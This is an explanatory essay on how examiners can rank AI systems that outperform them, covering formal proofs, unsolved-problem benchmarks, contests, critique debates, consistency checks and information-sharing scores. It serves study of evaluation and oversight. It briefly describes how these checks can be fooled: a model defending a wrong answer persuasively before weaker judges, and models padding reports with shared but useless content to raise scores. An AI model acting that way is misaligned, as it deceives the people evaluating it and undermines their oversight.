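Most mathematical proofs are hard to check because the reader has to follow every step. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that their 19-page paper looked "very approachable and clear," but the proof turned out to be wrong.

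According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence, the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he hadn't yet understood the proof himself, but trusted it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone over it and understood it.

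An examiner who uses Lean doesn't have to follow the proof, but she must make sure that the formal statement means what she intended. For example, one conjecture is about formulas that take a string of bits and give a value between 0 and 1. Each term of the formula multiplies at most d bits together. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the value has variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, regardless of the number of bits.

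Without that last condition, the conjecture would be easy to prove, because a standard inequality guarantees that in a string of n bits, some bit has an influence of at least 4v/n. If someone had written a formal statement that let the bound shrink as n grows, Lean would have accepted a short proof, but nobody would have learned anything about quantum computers from it.

Even small differences in wording need checking. PSI describes influence as the average change in one place and as the average squared change in another. For a bit that always shifts the value by 0.5, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.25. The difference is harmless here because each quantity is at least the square of the other, but seeing this takes some mathematics.

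This kind of checking can fall behind the production of results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, after trying about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

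### Solving a problem and understanding it

Even when an AI correctly proves the right statement, the proof may not contain new insights or methods. In September, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach. But that inference was based on experience with human mathematicians, so it may not hold for machines.

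The October results partly supported this worry. Aaronson reported that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which optimization tasks are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. But four specialists had already written an exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof when Aaronson announced the news.

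In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have also rewarded output for decades. Neither man treats the number of solved problems as a measure of understanding, so an examiner who cares about understanding has to grade it separately.

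First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade anonymous solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine. But the experts considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores, mainly because the exposition was weak. Human grading was practical because the problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. This method would be much slower for hundreds of long proofs.

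### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner doesn't need an answer key if she can check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces the Open Problems set, which contains problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Each has its own program for checking proposed solutions. One problem, for example, is to find a curve with a particular rare property, and the program can test whether a proposed curve has it.

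Because the problems had no known solutions, there is no reference answer that could be wrong, and no model can have memorized one. But writing the checking programs takes a lot of work, and the set leaves out any problem whose solution a program can't verify. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this restriction spares people from reading AI-generated proofs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only organization to have bought access to the programs. Access can't make a wrong solution right, but it gives a company an advantage by letting it check its attempts as it goes.

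Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use Lean so they can include problems whose solution is an argument. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, and five AI systems tried to prove or disprove each conjecture with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that announced successes are a poor way to measure AI systems because companies seldom reveal how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much help people gave. Choosing the problems and setting the budget in advance avoids these omissions. They accept that this method doesn't show how much of a solution came from earlier literature.

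The resulting order is partial. Astra dominates the other four systems on this set, but that is weak evidence that it is better at such problems in general. If two equally good systems solve two problems between them, one of them solves both about half the time. The four systems that scored zero may also differ greatly in ability, because a test that is much too hard has a floor, which hides differences between agents just as a ceiling does.

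Many unsolved questions have no automatic check. UQ, a benchmark from 2025, uses 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. AI models screen the proposed answers, and experts in the subject then check those that pass. This covers a wider range of subjects, but the judges may again know less than the agent.

### Contests

In a contest, the examiner only has to enforce the rules and recognize who won. The difficulty comes from the opponents, so it has no fixed ceiling. Two agents that both beat every person can still play each other.

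Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players move armies around a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. Each player sees only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then played in the public one-on-one competition for two months and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%.

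Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in that period. The agent played in less than 1% of those games, and it came first under all six versions of the rating formulas. Under five of the six, they report over 95% confidence that it was the strongest player, but this compares it only with the 571 players who had at least 100 games. Among all 14,616 players, the chance that somebody else was at least as good is 6% under one version and 25% under another.

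The agent's head-to-head results are more convincing than its rating, because ratings can mislead when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other top-rated human.

These wins are almost no evidence of how well the agent would do at other tasks. Its inputs describe a Generals.io board and its outputs are moves on that board, so it can't play chess at all. Straka and colleagues didn't train it for the site's team games or free-for-alls, which use nearly the same rules. Even in one-on-one play, part of its lead may come from speed, because players have only half a second per turn. People who had a minute to think might do better against it.

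Entering agents in many different games would give each one a broader profile, and many pairs of agents would probably be incomparable. But a contest also needs an agreed rule for who wins, and there is none for deciding between two proposals for reducing poverty. A court case has such a rule, though the side with the better lawyer may lose because its case is weaker.

### Looking for a mistake instead of confirming an answer

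It may be impossible for an examiner to confirm that a 50-page proof is correct but easy to confirm that one line divides by zero. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, base a whole benchmark on this difference. They count an answer as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that stands up to checking. The procedure has six steps:

1. One model writes a question and answers it.
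2. The other models look for flaws in the question or the answer. If a single objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. Another model answers the question.
4. The question's author accepts that answer or points out a specific error or gap.
5. If the author objects, the two models can debate for up to five turns each.
6. The remaining models vote on the objection. If they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

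Marro and colleagues prefer this to formal proof partly because much work has no formal specification. This is a strong reason, since even in mathematics people usually write proofs informally. Marro and colleagues also argue that when a formal proof is too long for people to read, we end up trusting the AI that wrote it. That seems mistaken, because a proof checker verifies every step no matter who wrote the proof.

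They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, making 352 questions, and the other seven tried to answer it. The four strongest models wrote a sound question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, even with five attempts at each. They dropped the unsound questions, which left 271 questions and 1,897 attempts to answer them.

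The human work took about 90 hours for 186 disputes, including those from trial runs, or about half an hour each on average. At that speed, checking an answer for each of the original 2,464 question-model pairs would have taken about 1,200 hours.

Each model gets one score for answering and another for setting questions. The probability that an answer survives is

σ(β − α − δ),

where σ is again the logistic function, β is the answerer's skill, α is the questioner's skill, and δ is how much harder the question is than the questioner's usual ones. If β is larger than α + δ by 1, the answer survives 73% of the time. The questioner's score also includes skill at finding errors, because the data can't separate the two. When an answer survives, either the question was easy or its author missed a mistake.

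The models' answering scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics contests. The four strongest models scored at least 82% on the contests, and the four weakest at most 28%. Placing the strong group above the weak one and ordering the models within each group at random would give an average correlation of 0.76. The result therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but it provides little evidence about whether it ranks the leading models correctly.

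The correlation between models' skill at answering questions and their skill at setting them was only 0.69. Marro and colleagues also report a measure based on pairs of models, 0.47, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders on the two skills. If both skills count, those pairs are incomparable. Marro and colleagues advise against treating the questioner's score as a measure of capability outside the benchmark.

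### Are weak models a fair stand-in for people?

Nobody can yet test how well people would judge disputes between models far more capable than them in every way. Marro and colleagues therefore replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking of answerers hardly changed, correlating with the original at 0.98 or higher. When GPT-3.5 adjudicated, the order of the eight models stayed the same, although GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly by GPT-5.4's assessment. Marro and colleagues conclude that judging a specific objection can remain reliable even when the judge is much weaker than the models.

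The test was too easy to support much confidence in that conclusion. Only 44 disputes about answers reached a person, so a different final adjudicator had little chance to change the ranking. False accusations were also rare. The unanimous panels upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, so a judge who always sided with the critic would have agreed with the panels 98% of the time.

Answerers could also concede during the debate, and judges were told that a concession confirms the objection. A judge may then only have to notice the admission, but GPT-3.5 sometimes failed even at this. In one dispute, the answerer admitted confusing two standard ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. GPT-3.5 wrote that the criticism was valid but recorded a win for the answerer.

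The human verdicts weren't a fully independent standard either, because the adjudicators could use language models for help and skip questions outside their competence. The sample questions that Marro and colleagues print look like exercises for advanced students, and the adjudicators, who had master's degrees or doctorates, could probably understand them.

Marro and colleagues offer further evidence that weak models make good critics. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of GPT-3.5's. But nearly all of these critiques seem to have alleged an error. Marro and colleagues also report F1 scores, which give no credit for correctly passing a sound answer. The scores are almost exactly what the agreement rates would produce if no model had ever correctly passed one. (For GPT-3.5, an agreement rate of 95.3% would give the reported 0.976.) If nearly all the critiques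 did allege errors, the agreement rates show that weak critics are usually right when they allege an error, but not how many errors they miss.

A superhuman model might refuse to concede a wrong answer and instead defend it with an argument its judges can't fault. A fairer experiment would give weak judges equal numbers of true and false accusations, tell the answerers never to concede, and use problems whose answers the experimenters know but the judges couldn't find. In the earlier experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Judging one narrow objection is probably easier than choosing between whole answers, but these results don't show how much easier.

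Some wrong answers went unrefuted. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. For any two of the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors go unrefuted as models improve, but it could also mean that strong models make the same mistakes.

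### Contradictions

Contradictions can also reveal errors in a single agent's answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 70% chance of winning a match and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of not winning it. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Even an examiner who knows nothing about the teams can work out that at least one forecast is wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more, whatever the true chance is.

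Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed evaluating superhuman models by looking for contradictions in their outputs in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They tested models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

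The examiner has to know how the answers should be related, which is often much easier than knowing the answers. For example, she needs to know that a chess position and its mirror image have the same value once neither side can castle, but she needn't know who is winning. An agent that remembers its first answer can make the second consistent with it, so she should put the two questions to separate copies of the agent.

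Finding no contradictions doesn't show that an agent is right. A forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning is consistent. A better-informed forecaster who says 81% and 20% is slightly inconsistent, because the two add up to 101%, so a ranking by consistency would place the ignorant forecaster higher. Checking more relationships between questions helps, because someone who gives 50% to both "wins by any margin" and "wins by at least three goals" is probably wrong. But a consistent set of false beliefs can pass every such check.

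Contradictions between agents set an upper limit on their accuracy. If two agents give incompatible answers to 20 of 100 questions, they must make at least 20 mistakes between them, so their average score can't be more than 90. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit, because two agents that agree on all 100 questions could both be wrong every time.

### Information that models share

Despite this risk, agreement can be useful evidence when agents work separately. If two people separately describe a flood in chapter 7 of an obscure book, they probably both read it. Peer prediction methods reward a report based on how it relates to other people's reports, so the examiner doesn't need to know the truth.

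*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) applies this idea to AI models. Several models report on the same source, such as a document to summarize. The examiner, also an AI model, receives pairs of reports and judges whether both come from the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs it identifies correctly, plus the share of non-matching pairs it identifies correctly, minus 1. If it gets 80% of the matching pairs and 90% of the others right, the score is 0.7. If the models write only that the document is interesting, the examiner can only guess, and the score is about zero.

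The score estimates a form of mutual information, which is how much one report tells you about another. Changing a report without going back to the source can't increase this information. For example, rewriting a summary to sound more impressive can sway a judge who is asked which summary is better, but it doesn't increase the information the summary shares with another model's summary.

Claude Shannon's measure of mutual information, the usual one, can be extremely hard to estimate reliably. Robertson and Koyejo prove that without assumptions about the reports, certifying another 20 bits can take about 1,000 times as many pairs. Their own measure can't exceed 1, and the same theorem allows them to certify values close to 1 with few pairs.

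One test checked whether the method could distinguish pairs of faithful reports from pairs in which one report was problematic. Under attacks designed to disguise the problem, the method scored the faithful pair higher 70% to 77% of the time. AI judges that graded quality directly were right 54% to 67% of the time, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method is therefore harder to fool than those judges, but it still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

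Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that models can defeat their method by adding shared but unhelpful material. For example, two models could end their summaries with the document's longest word, which would identify the source without helping any reader. Models with similar training might also make the same mistakes without coordination.

Shared mistakes can affect a ranking by plain agreement. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. P and Q get the same 15 wrong, and R gets 5 different ones wrong. P and Q agree with each other on all 100 questions, but each agrees with R on only 80, so R ranks last even though it is the most accurate.

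| Model | Correct answers | Average agreement with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85 | 90 |
| Q | 85 | 90 |
| R | 95 | 80 |

R is the most accurate model, but it comes last because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

An unusually capable agent fares somewhat better under mutual information than under plain agreement. In principle, an honest report that contains everything in another report and more scores at least as high. But facts that only one agent notices don't raise its score, because they provide no information about the other agents' reports. A model that summarized a medical scan exactly as the other models did, and also reported a tumor they had all missed, could get the same score as them.

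### What the five methods cover

| Method | What the examiner must be able to do | Resulting order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | State the problem correctly and run the check | Partial, by which problems each agent solves | Most work has no such check |
| Contests | Enforce the rules and recognize a win | A rating for one game | Results don't carry over to other tasks |
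| Critique | Judge whether one alleged error is real | Separate ratings for answering and for setting questions | Critics or judges may miss errors |
| Consistency | Know how answers should be related | By number of contradictions, which may not follow capability | False answers can be consistent |
| Shared information | Tell whether two reports have the same source | A score relative to the other agents | Agents can share errors, and unique knowledge earns nothing |

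The hospital could use several of these methods on a proposed treatment policy. A program could check that no dose exceeds the legal limit. Critics could point out a dangerous combination of drugs, and a consistency check could reveal that the policy treats two identical patients differently. The hospital could reject bad policies this way, but none of the checks would show which of the remaining policies would keep patients alive longest.

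Suppose one AI system is better at everything a hospital can check, but another designs policies that save more lives. If the hospital can't check how many lives a policy would save, the first system will appear to dominate the second. The hospital would be right to conclude that the first system is better at the checkable work, but it couldn't tell from this ranking whose policy to adopt.

Training could widen this gap. Developers can reward a model for right answers using the same automatic checks that examiners use to grade it, so models may improve faster at checkable work than at other work. An examiner who used a model's record in formal mathematics to estimate its skill at designing policies would then tend to overestimate that skill.
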